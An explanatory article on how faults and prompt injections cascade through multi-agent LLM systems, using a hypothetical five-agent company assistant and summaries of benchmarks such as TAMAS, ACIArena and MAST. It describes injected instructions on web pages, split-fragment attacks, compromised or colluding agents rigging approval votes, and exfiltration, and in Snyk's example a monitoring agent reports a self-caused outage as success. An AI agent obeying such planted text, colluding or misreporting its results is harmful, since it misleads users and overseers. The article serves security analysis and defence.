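# Cascading failures in multi-agent AI systems: how one faulty or compromised agent spreads harm through other agents and their tools

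## Agents, tools and the links between them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that work on tasks together. The agents exchange messages, keep shared notes and hand work to one another, and some of that work involves real actions, such as sending an email, changing a record or running code. A cascading failure starts in a single agent or tool and becomes wider or worse because of the links to the others. It may begin with an accidental error, such as misreading a table, or with text that an attacker has placed on a web page. Testing each agent separately does not show whether the group is safe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) bases its guidance for organisations on the premise that interactions between agents produce failures that no single agent has when it works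 alone.

### One agent and its tools

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. By itself, it only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can read inputs, send messages and act through tools. The software around the model, called scaffolding, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. Reid and colleagues describe a common version of this loop, called ReAct, in which the model writes a plan for its current situation, takes an action, observes the result and starts again. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that its output would count as planning if a person had written it.

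An agent works in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last, whereas in a workflow a developer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model fills in each one. Workflows also pass errors from step to step, so the distinction matters less for failures than one might expect.

A tool is any outside function that an agent can call, such as a browser, a database, a code runner or an email account. For example, an agent might have a tool for querying a customer database. Before the task begins, the scaffolding adds the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs to the model's input. To call the tool, the model outputs its name and a query in an agreed format. The scaffolding recognises the format, pauses the model, attaches the database password and runs the query. It then adds the returned rows to the model's input as text and runs the model again.

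The model writes a request and ordinary software carries it out, so the model never accesses the database directly. The actions an agent can take therefore depend on which requests that software accepts and whose password it attaches, and a developer can restrict both without changing the model.

### Data and commands in one window

A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. The model retains nothing between runs, so the scaffolding has to supply everything relevant each time: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions, the results of earlier tool calls, messages from other agents and any saved notes. All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

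Markers in the sequence label its parts, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than the words of a web page. This helps, but the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will always favor the user's words. Older software can separate commands from data more strictly. A program that looks up a customer by name can send the database the command and the name separately, and the database will then never run the name as a command, whatever somebody has typed. A language model has no separate channel for commands, so it may treat a sentence from a web page as information or as an order, and its response can vary with the wording, the rest of the context and chance.

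Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, an agent might open a supplier's page to find a price, and the page might also contain a sentence asking AI assistants to recommend that supplier. The attempt works if the agent's answer includes the recommendation, and fails if the agent ignores the sentence and just reports the price. The supplier only has to put the text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need to break into any system.

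Developers can't solve this by telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside material, because much useful work requires following such instructions. A coding agent has to follow the installation steps in a manual. An agent told to "deal with this support ticket" has to do roughly what the ticket asks. The model must judge which instructions fall within the job, using the same mixed text that contains the attack.

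### Four links between agents

With a second agent, there is a new place for injected text to go. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, define such a system as two or more separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. They list four ways in which this happens:

- **Messages.** One agent's output becomes part of another agent's context window.
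- **Shared state.** One agent writes to a memory, file, cache or plan, and another reads it, perhaps days later. The influence can return after the original exchange has ended.
- **Joint decisions.** Several agents vote, debate or report to a judge, and the system acts on the combined result. Agreement is worth less when the agents run on the same model or rely on the same source, because they may all be wrong for the same reason.
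- **Delegated actions.** One agent hands another a task together with permission to act, and the second agent uses a tool that the first may not have.

This definition does not depend on the number of models. Five agents that run on one model form a multi-agent system. A single agent is not one, even if it sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Prompt injection can spread through any of the links between agents. Yang and colleagues note that it may stay with the agent that read it, but it may also travel in a message, persist in shared state, influence a joint decision or gain authority through delegation.

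Systems with all four links are in use, though probably not yet in most companies. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 15% of organisations had reached scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents across business functions. Another 43% were expanding agents across functions, and 42% were testing small numbers of agents or running a few deployments. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in the United States between April and June 2026, and included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all firms must be lower. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a broader survey by McKinsey, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, against 22% from smaller ones. However, these figures include agents that work alone.

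Deployed agents generally have less freedom than research prototypes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 86 systems in production or pilot use, as described by practitioners, and 68% of those systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. In 16 of the 20 companies and teams interviewed in depth, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some let their agents read from live systems but not change them. The exact shares may have changed since the data ended in November 2025, and the sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks. Still, the findings suggest that many real systems have a person somewhere along the path that a fault would take. However, 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

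### A company assistant

An imaginary company assistant has five agents: an orchestrator and four workers. The orchestrator splits up a task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Among the workers, the reader browses the web, the analyst queries a customer database, the coder runs code and the mailer sends email. Each worker has only its own tool, and the orchestrator has none of these four tools. All five agents can read and write one shared memory.

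A company's parcel carrier is about to raise its rates, so a sales manager types a request to find the affected customers and write to them with their new delivery costs.

The orchestrator writes a plan into the shared memory and sends the reader a message asking for the new rates. The reader calls its browser tool, which loads the text of the carrier's page into the reader's context window. Most of the page is irrelevant, so the reader saves a one-line summary in the shared memory: the rate for parcels over 20 kilograms rises by 8% next month.

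Next the orchestrator asks the analyst for the customers who receive such parcels. The analyst takes the 20-kilogram limit from the reader's note, queries the database and saves a list of 214 customers. The coder then reads the note and the list, writes a short program that works out each customer's new cost, runs it and saves the results. The analyst and the coder have both relied on the reader's work through shared state, without exchanging any messages with the reader.

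Before anything leaves the company, the reader, the analyst and the coder make a joint decision. The orchestrator asks each of them whether the figures are fit to send, and goes ahead if at least two approve. This check is weaker than it looks, because the analyst and the coder know about the rate rise only from the reader's note. Unless one of them checks the carrier's page, all three approvals depend on the reader having read it correctly.

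Finally, the orchestrator gives the mailer the list, the figures and the task of sending the letters. The sales manager's request gave the assistant permission to write to these customers, and the orchestrator passes that permission to the mailer, so sending the letters is a delegated action. The mailer calls its email tool 214 times.

Nothing has gone wrong here, yet a line from an outside website has reached the inboxes of 214 customers through an agent that never accessed the website. The mailer reads the 8% figure from a company file. It can trace the figure to a web page only if somebody built the system to keep provenance, the record of where a claim, instruction or permission came from and what it passed through. Yang and colleagues point out that every exchange in a run can be valid on its own while the whole becomes unsafe, because a summary or handover has dropped the origin or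 purpose that a later decision needed.

### Chain, star and mesh

The pattern of who can send to whom is the system's topology. Yang and colleagues find several in the research literature, rings and trees among them, but three come up most in what follows. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, every worker exchanges messages with a hub and none with another worker. In a mesh, which many papers call a complete graph, every agent can send to every other. For five agents, with links that run both ways, the patterns compare like this:

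| Topology | Links among five agents | Most steps between any two agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chain | 4 | 4 |
| Star | 4 | 2 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1 |

A mesh of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so a mesh of 20 has 190, while a chain or star of 20 has 19.

In a star arrangement, one orchestrator directs the workers around it. Reid and colleagues warn that if the orchestrator divides the task badly or picks the wrong worker, every agent downstream is affected. The workers are poorly placed to notice the mistake because they generally see only their own part. The nearest equivalent to a mesh that Reid and colleagues describe is the "collaborative swarm", a loosely structured group whose agents communicate in many directions without central control. The concern there is groupthink, in which agents confirm one another's made-up claims.

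The company assistant's message routes form a star, with the orchestrator at the hub. But the agents also share a memory, and the other four can read anything the reader agent saves there without going through the orchestrator. The links of influence are therefore much closer to a mesh. A diagram of message routes alone would not show these links, and a safeguard that inspects only what passes through the hub would miss them.

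### Errors and compromises

Suppose the reader misreads the carrier's table and saves a rise of 18% instead of 8%. Language models make such errors where a person would not expect them. Reid and colleagues give several reasons: a model may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one that seems easier, a small change in phrasing can alter its answer, it can follow earlier instructions less reliably as the context fills up, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. In their example, a forecasting agent that is good at reading seasonal trends misreads a bar chart, and the agents that order materials, schedule the factory and arrange shipping all depend on its forecast. They say an agent typically accepts such an input without question, whereas a human colleague might stop and check it. They argue this from the known weaknesses of language models and don't measure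 how often it happens.

Now suppose that the carrier's page shows 8%, but someone has planted text on it that the reader treats as an instruction to record 18%. The reader is then a compromised agent, meaning that an attacker steers its behaviour. The line in the shared memory may be identical to the one from the accidental misreading. The analyst, the coder and the mailer handle it the same way, and the same 214 customers get a wrong price.

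Errors and compromises can therefore spread along the same links, but an attacker can choose a target, while a misreading spreads to whichever agents happen to use it. An attacker who knows or guesses that the assistant has a mailer can write text for the reader to pick up and the mailer to act on, and can rewrite it if the first version fails. A defence may also catch one kind of problem and miss the other. For example, a filter that searches messages for hostile instructions will pass the misread "18%", because it contains no instruction.

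Yang and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the system. In the company assistant, an outsider might control a web page that the reader visits. A user with an ordinary login might type a harmful request directly. An attacker might also control one of the five agents, or a component they all depend on, such as the shared memory store. Someone who controlled the store could change the carrier's rate after the reader had recorded it correctly, and every agent would then use the false figure, even while working as designed.

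## What makes a failure a cascade, and how to test for it

A failure is a cascade if it meets three conditions: it starts in one agent or tool, it crosses at least one link to another agent, and its effect is wider or worse because of that link. The reader's wrong rate meets all three when it reaches 214 customers, whether the error began as a misreading or an attack.

If the analyst copies the wrong rate into its notes and nobody uses it, the fault has crossed a link but done no extra harm, so there is no cascade. If the mailer gets an address wrong and sends a private letter to a stranger, the harm may be serious, but this isn't a cascade either, because the harm would have been the same without any other agent.

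The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes cascading failures in its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). They are entry ASI08 of ten, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and are described as false signals that pass through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". Several neighbouring entries describe how a fault arises, such as poisoned memory (ASI06) or forged messages between agents (ASI07), whereas ASI08 covers what happens afterwards. The security company Snyk explains in its training lesson *Cascading Failures* that ASI08 depends on how a defect spreads, not where it came from, and that a problem confined to one compromised agent or input belongs under another heading. A single incident can therefore fall under two entries, for example ASI06 for the planted memory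 and ASI08 for the spread. The trade publication SC Media reports that the symptoms OWASP lists include rapid propagation and spread from one customer's system to another's.

Snyk illustrates the category with an invented company whose agents manage its cloud servers. A cost tool starts returning figures in the wrong unit, so services running at 30% to 80% of capacity appear to run at 3% to 8%. The planning agent concludes that the company has too many servers and stores that conclusion in memory. The deployment agent shuts down servers across several regions, and the security agent approves because no rule forbids it. Alerts then fall because many requests no longer reach the services that would raise them. The monitoring agent reports the drop as a success and the planning agent proposes further cuts, with every agent doing the job it was given.

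### Shared causes and overloads

Suppose ten agents run on the same model and each reads the carrier's table for itself. The model tends to misread tables with this layout, and all ten record 18%. This is a common-cause failure, though it can look like a cascade. One weakness produced ten separate errors, and no agent passed anything to another. All ten would still be wrong if there were no links between them.

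Common causes and cascades can also occur together. If three of the ten agents misread the table when they work alone, and eight are wrong once they exchange messages, then about three of the errors come from the shared weakness and about five from the exchange. Someone who looked only at the connected group would count eight errors and couldn't tell how many came from each cause.

In network science, "cascade" often refers to overload. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based Attacks on Complex Networks*, modelled failures in networks such as power grids and the internet. Each node in their model has a load *L*, the number of shortest routes that run through it, and a capacity of (1 + *α*)*L*, where *α* is its spare margin. When a node fails, traffic takes other routes. Any node pushed over its capacity then fails too, and the traffic shifts again. Motter and Lai found that when loads are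 very uneven, the loss of one heavily loaded node can bring down a large part of the network.

An overload meets all three conditions for a cascade, but it works differently from the spread of a wrong shipping rate. In a grid, healthy nodes fail because they have too much to carry, and a larger *α* protects them. The analyst that reads a wrong rate works normally but passes on a wrong result, so more computing power wouldn't help. Groups of agents can also be overloaded, for instance when an orchestrator keeps sending a crashed worker's tasks to the others until they reach their usage limits. Most research on agents, though, concerns the spread of false claims, instructions and permissions.

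### Four roles for interaction

A failure can happen in a multi-agent system without having much to do with there being several agents. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a security failure. Applied to the company assistant, they look like this:

| Role of interaction | What the links contribute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Little: the effect stays about the same without them | The reader obeys text on a web page and gives the sales manager a false rate |
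| Amplified | The effect can occur without them, but they make it likelier, wider, longer-lasting, more privileged or more damaging | The false rate, which would have misled one manager, reaches 214 customers |
| Composition-induced | The effect appears only when agents or steps combine | Two harmless pieces of text form a harmful instruction once the orchestrator joins them |
| Structurally multi-agent | The property at stake exists only between agents | Two compromised workers agree beforehand to approve false figures, and win the vote |

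An effect is a cascade if it starts in one place and is amplified as it spreads. An effect that is inherited without being amplified doesn't qualify. Neither does collusion that starts in two agents at once, however much harm it does, because it has no single origin.

### Removing the link and running again

Yang and colleagues propose telling these roles apart by removing the relation between the agents and checking whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. For the company assistant, an experimenter would first choose a property to protect, such as that no customer receives a wrong price. They would then plant the wrong rate in the reader's note, run the assistant many times and count the runs in which wrong prices go out. They would repeat the same number of runs with one link removed and everything else unchanged, including the model, the task and the planted error. The difference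 between the two counts estimates how much the link contributed to the failure.

One run of each kind isn't enough, since a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose wrong prices go out in 12 of 20 runs with the link and 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance, is about 16 points. With 200 runs of each kind and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and a 15-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

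Removing a link can also stop the useful work. If the other agents can't see the reader's note, no letters go out, including those with wrong prices. The link then looks dangerous, even though the system needs it to send any letters. A fairer comparison keeps the link and replaces the false note with a correct one. Similarly, Yang and colleagues warn that a change to a system's design often alters several things at once, such as message routes, shared memory and permissions. An experimenter who changes all of these together can't tell which one mattered.

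For a structurally multi-agent failure, removing the relation between agents makes the question meaningless. For example, collusion can't rig a vote with only one voter. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the relation and comparing versions of it. A test could let the two compromised workers exchange messages before the vote in half of the runs and prevent it in the other half.

A harder case is an attack that splits an instruction into two fragments, each harmless by itself, and places them where different agents will read them. Yang and colleagues cite *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) as an experiment that isolates the effect of combining fragments, because it also tests them singly. A full comparison needs four sets of runs: neither fragment, only the first, only the second, and both. If harm appears only with both, blocking either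 fragment prevents all of it, and an experimenter who blocked only one would wrongly attribute all the harm to that fragment. The failure starts in the agent that combines the fragments, because no agent has failed before then. It becomes a cascade only if the result then does damage through other agents.

Removing one link at a time can fail to show how an error spread if it travelled by two routes. Suppose the coder finds the false rate in the shared memory and also receives it in a message from the orchestrator. If the experimenter removes only the memory entry or only the message, the coder still gets the false rate from the other, so both links look harmless. The experimenter has to remove them together to see that they carried the error.

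The result also depends on what the group is compared with. If the experimenter replaces all five agents with a single agent that has all four tools, and gives it the same misreading, that agent will probably write to the same 214 customers. The failure is then inherited when compared with the single agent, but amplified when compared with a group in which the false note never leaves the reader. Both results can hold because the fault did spread through the group, but dividing the work among five agents made the outcome no worse than giving it all to one. Anyone who claims that multi-agent systems are more dangerous than single agents needs the comparison with a single agent.

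### What 44 evaluations compare

Few studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 study inherited or amplified effects, which a single agent could also suffer, and only 6 of the 21 run a single agent for comparison. The other 15 either test the attack only in a group or compare one group with another. They show that the attack works in a group, but not that it would have failed or done less damage against one agent.

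Another count covers 36 works on effects with no meaningful single-agent counterpart. (The two counts add up to more than 44, so at least 13 works are in both.) Only 12 of the 36 vary the relation under study. Yang and colleagues give the example of MESA, which removes or masks individual communication links. Another example, CalBench, changes the models and the coordination rules but keeps the limits on private information fixed. The remaining 24 use some other control or have no clear comparison of this kind. Together, the 44 works are better evidence that attacks succeed in groups of agents than that the links between agents are responsible for that success.

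Even detailed logs may not show which events depended on which. Twenty of the works examine full execution traces, the step-by-step records of a run, but only one, Agent-BOM, reports an explicit graph of these dependencies. A trace of the company assistant might show that the reader loaded a page, that an entry in memory changed and that the mailer sent 214 letters, but not necessarily that the letters used that entry. A dependency graph would show this, though Yang and colleagues point out that even a graph doesn't prove causation. They recommend replaying the run with the suspected step changed or removed.

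Most of the test systems are also more static than real ones can be. In 42 of the 44 works, the set of agents is fixed before the run begins, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. We can therefore learn little from these studies about systems that agents from several organisations can join and leave. Only 18 of the works give the exact number of agents, and without that number another team can hardly rebuild the system and remove a link from it.

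### What an attack success rate leaves out

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reached its goal. The goal and the unit differ across studies. If an attacker steers one of five agents in every run, the success rate is 100% per run and 20% per agent. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers can rank or combine these rates only if their definitions match, and suggest including the unit in the name, such as "per-run" or "per-message" success rate.

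Even with a clear definition, a single rate can hide how far an attack travels. Consider an attack with three stages: the reader obeys the planted text, the instruction passes to a second agent, and that agent uses a tool. The probability of each stage applies only to attempts that got through the stage before. In one system the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and in another they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. Both multiply to 0.162, a success rate of about 16%. Out of 1,000 attempts:

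| System | Get into the reader | Reach a second agent | Trigger the tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops most attacks late (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | 900 | 810 | 162 |
| Stops most attacks at entry (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | 200 | 180 | 162 |

In the late-stopping system, 648 attempts reach a second agent without triggering the tool. They count as failed attacks, but the planted instruction is now in another agent's context and perhaps in shared memory, where it may cause trouble later. The early-stopping system has 18 such attempts. The two systems also need different repairs. The late-stopping system relies almost entirely on the last step to stop attacks. If a new permission raised an attack's chance of passing that step from 0.2 to 0.9, the success rate would rise to 73%. The early-stopping system would reach the same rate if its entry check failed. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results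 stage by stage whenever a study makes claims about spread.

### TAMAS and ACIArena

Two recent benchmarks, standard tests that researchers can run on different systems, go beyond the attacks that earlier ones tried on single agents. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes five systems of four agents each, one each for news, education, finance, healthcare and law, along with 300 attack cases, 100 harmless tasks and 211 simulated tools. Three of its six attack types were already known from single agents: hostile instructions in the user's request, hostile instructions in outside material, and false claims that the user has authority. In the other three, an agent produces nonsense, several agents collude, or agents with similar jobs deliberately contradict each other.

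Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten language models with three ways of organising the agents: under a central orchestrator, in a fixed order, or with each agent deciding whom to hand over to. These arrangements can be compared on the same tasks, but all three are multi-agent, so the comparison can't show whether a single agent would have failed too. The success conditions also vary between attacks. A hostile instruction in the user's request succeeds if an agent calls a malicious tool that the researchers added to the toolset, which can happen without any link between agents. Contradicting agents can succeed just by leaving the task unfinished.

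*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings six existing multi-agent systems under one interface and provides 1,356 test cases built from 28 attacks. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its role description or messages that the attacker alters in transit. They are designed to make the system do something unintended (hijacking), to spoil its work (disruption) or to make it leak information (exfiltration). Each test has only one malicious agent, and the tasks come from mathematics, programming, science and medicine.

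To measure spread, An and colleagues move the malicious agent around the system and record the success rate from each position. They then take a weighted average, the Propagation Vulnerability Index:

PVI = Σ (*L*ᵢ × ASRᵢ) / Σ *L*ᵢ

Here *L*ᵢ is the smallest number of steps from agent *i* to the final answer, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when agent *i* is malicious. The index gives more weight to attacks from agents farther from the answer. For example, if agents one, two and three steps away have success rates of 60%, 30% and 30%, the index is 35%. If the most distant agent has the 60% rate instead, the index is 45%. The plain average is 40% in both cases. Because the index uses only the final answer, it can't distinguish an attack that failed at entry from one that failed at the last step. It is also high for any system that is equally vulnerable at every agent, so it can be interpreted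 only alongside the plain average.

Some of their results also show why the purpose of an attack matters. One defence, called Sandwich, repeats the task description to the agent to keep it on task. In MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software team, the defence cut the hijacking success rate on programming tasks from 79% to 10% and the disruption rate from 80% to zero, but the exfiltration rate rose from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues explain that the exfiltration attacks hide their aim inside the legitimate task, so repeating the task reinforces the attack. An average over the three aims would have shown a large improvement and hidden the rise in exfiltration. The most dangerous position also changes with the aim. In CAMEL, a system based on role-play between agents, it was the critic for hijacking, the agent that specifies the task for disruption, and the assistant for exfiltration.

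A low attack success rate may also mean that the system works poorly. With GPT-4o-mini on medical tasks, hijacking never succeeded against CAMEL but succeeded 47% of the time against AutoGen. However, CAMEL solved only 7% of the medical tasks without an attack, compared with 67% for AutoGen. An and colleagues say that CAMEL may have failed to carry out the injected instructions, just as it failed most of the medical tasks.

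They also conclude that the pattern of links between agents doesn't alone determine how safe a system is. In a separate experiment they kept the links fixed and changed the agents' roles, and the same attack went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. They credit part of CAMEL's resistance to its critic, which communicates in one direction only. They may be right, but comparing whole systems can't separate the critic's effect from that of CAMEL's general weakness at the tasks. A better test would be to run CAMEL again without the critic, on tasks it can solve. Newer models would also be worth testing. An and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen2.5-7B, and say they left out more advanced models such as GPT-5 because of cost.

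## How a false claim passes from agent to agent

TAMAS and ACIArena both test attacks, but a false claim can also spread while every agent does its job. For example, when the reader misreads 8% as 18%, it saves only the figure in a one-line note for the other agents. In a direct report to the sales manager, it might have added that the table's headings were unclear. The coder then multiplies each customer's costs by 1.18, and the orchestrator mentions "the 18% rise" when it asks the agents to approve the figures. By the time the mailer starts, several texts in the shared memory are consistent with 18%. They look like confirmation, but they all come from the reader's original mistake.

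Each of these steps is reasonable. A summary has to leave something out, and a program can't multiply a price by "probably 18%". But the first restatement drops the doubt and the source, and no later agent can recover them without going back to the original page.

Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. It requires both of the weaknesses they describe, uneven competence and uncritical acceptance. If models failed only at tasks that look hard, developers would know where to put checks. Agents would also stop some of the unexpected errors if they routinely questioned what they received.

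*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents settled on a confident number without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. A single case can't establish how often this happens. Such failures are also easy to miss. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal.

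### Adoption

To measure spread, researchers need a rule for deciding when a claim has passed from one agent to another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow one "atomic falsehood" at a time, meaning the smallest statement that can be false by itself. An agent adopts the falsehood if its output does either of two things:

- **Direct statement.** The output states the claim or logically implies it. The orchestrator does this when it mentions "the 18% rise".
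- **Silent reliance.** The output doesn't state the claim, but its conclusion or action would no longer hold if somebody removed the claim from the agent's context or replaced it with its opposite. The mailer does this when it tells a customer that a €50 delivery will cost €59, without mentioning any percentage.

An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it, so a search for "18%" would wrongly count an agent that wrote "the 18% figure is wrong". It would also miss the mailer's letter. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no measure can miss partial effects, such as when an agent relaxes a requirement without fully accepting the false claim.

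They distinguish two ways for a claim to be wrong. A factuality error contradicts the facts, and a faithfulness error contradicts the material the agent was given or isn't supported by it. The reader's 18% is both, because the page in its context gives 8%. The coder's figures contain only a factuality error, because the coder was told 18% and used it correctly. A check that compares each agent's output with that agent's inputs could catch the reader's error, but it would pass the coder and every agent after it.

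### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested how far one false claim spreads in six popular software frameworks for building multi-agent systems: LangChain, MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL. Each group had three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source migration in the first agent's instructions, then recorded which agents adopted it.

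In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In LangChain, the sixth, an average of 89.2% had, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points between runs. Reviewers and quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop the spread. Its speed depended on which agents could send messages to which others (see the next section).

Xie and colleagues made adoption more likely by putting the notice in the entry agent's system-level instructions, which come from the developer and which models learn to give the most weight. The entry agent was doing what it had been told. The other agents' behaviour is more informative, because they received the notice only through the work and messages of other agents. In LangChain's four-agent chain, if the entry agent always adopted the notice, the other three did so about 86% of the time.

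A false claim that arrives in an ordinary message has a much harder time. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted one as a plain message and checked whether the group's final product contained it. The rate was near zero in almost all combinations of framework and task. The highest was 46.7%, or 28 of 60 runs, for MetaGPT on calculation problems. The two experiments used different claims and counted different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of placement alone. It does suggest that the near-total spread of the notice depended on an entry agent that treated it as settled. (Wording that makes a planted message look official raises the rate sharply, as a later section describes.)

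The experiment also doesn't show how current models would behave. Xie and colleagues don't name the model that ran the agents, and mention GPT-4o-mini only as part of a defence. The reviewers may have missed the false claim because they had no way to check it, rather than because they were careless. In the LangChain chain, for example, the reviewer saw only what the earlier agents had produced, and an engineer's code wouldn't show that a notice about a data source was out of date.

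### Chains in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors mostly shrank as text passed along a chain. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt. Each later agent received the same prompt along with all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts and had a language model judge how well supported they were. This gave a "hallucination" score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. (A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support.)

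In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. In two-agent chains it fell from 0.41 to 0.35. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched the claims in each answer with those in the next, to see what had happened to them:

| What the next agent did | Share of claim transitions |
|---|---:|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
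| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 1.6% |

The next agent weakened a false claim more than twice as often as it made one worse, which suggests that restatement does not always turn a guess into a certainty. However, about a fifth of the transitions kept the false claim. A separate score for factual accuracy also fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, which Jamshidi and colleagues explain by noting that later agents removed some true details along with the false ones.

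Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models, which were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. GPT-5.3's average score is exactly the mean of the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA's exactly equals the third agent's score, so it seems that GPT-5.3 wrote every first answer in the main runs and LLaMA every third one. The score would then fall along the chain even if LLaMA wrote better-supported answers without any help from the earlier drafts.

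Comparing different orders helps to separate these explanations. Three-agent chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.26 and 0.27, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 and 0.34. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.42 when it wrote the first draft, so somewhat more than half of the improvement remains when it also does the last step. Some of the improvement doesn't need a second agent, since a single model that revised its own draft reached 0.37.

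Errors most likely shrank here, while the outdated notice spread, because the later agents could compare a false sentence about photosynthesis with what they had learned in training. Training could not have taught them whether a particular team had moved its data. An experiment with planted errors in these same chains would have tested this explanation. Jamshidi and colleagues include one in their design, along with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for either.

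### When one agent has read something false

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, giving false information to some agents and not to others. They had a language model write 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions on common sense, moral judgment and general knowledge. They tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, three open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run). A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant text typically lowered it by at most 6 points, so the harm came from the false content and not from the extra text.

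Next, three copies of a model debated each question, and none, one, two or all three had read the false passage. No agent was trying to deceive the others. For comparison, Becker and colleagues had three copies answer without discussion, gave the passage to the same number of copies, and took the majority answer. This removes the exchange between agents while keeping the exposure to false information the same. Most of the security evaluations in the previous section lack this kind of control.

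With one misinformed agent, debate looked robust but was never significantly better than a simple vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate ended in a vote. During debate, the misinformed agent sometimes persuades one of the two uninformed agents, which could otherwise outvote it.

The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than the others, but it disagreed with them far more often, which gave its false answer more chances to spread. Becker and colleagues measured how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with another agent held that agent's answer one turn later. (They also call this adoption, but it covers only final answers and leaves out silent reliance.) Uninformed agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer no more often than to the answer of an uninformed agent that disagreed with them.

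The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This suggests a risk for systems in which the last agent in a sequence decides the outcome.

These numbers come from tests with unusually effective misinformation. For the debates, Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other language models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the two-choice tasks, these passages lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as passages without that confirmation.

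### Failures without an attacker

Controlled experiments show how a planted falsehood spreads, but not which failures occur when nobody plants one. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied those failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* because multi-agent systems often perform only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Their dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces (1,642 according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026) from seven frameworks, on tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance. They studied 150 traces closely to build a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They then used a language model to label the full set and report that its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators.

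MAST divides failures into three groups. System design issues include agents that disobey the task description or repeat steps. Misalignment between agents includes ignoring another agent's input and carrying on with an ambiguous request instead of asking about it. Verification failures include checks that reach the wrong conclusion. An error like the reader's can begin in any of these groups, but it usually spreads to other agents only through a failure in the last two, such as when an agent doesn't ask about an unclear figure and a check then passes it.

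Another team's data support the importance of checking. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a system in which a controller directs investigations, and compared successful runs with failed ones. The clearest difference was in incorrect verification:

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
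| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

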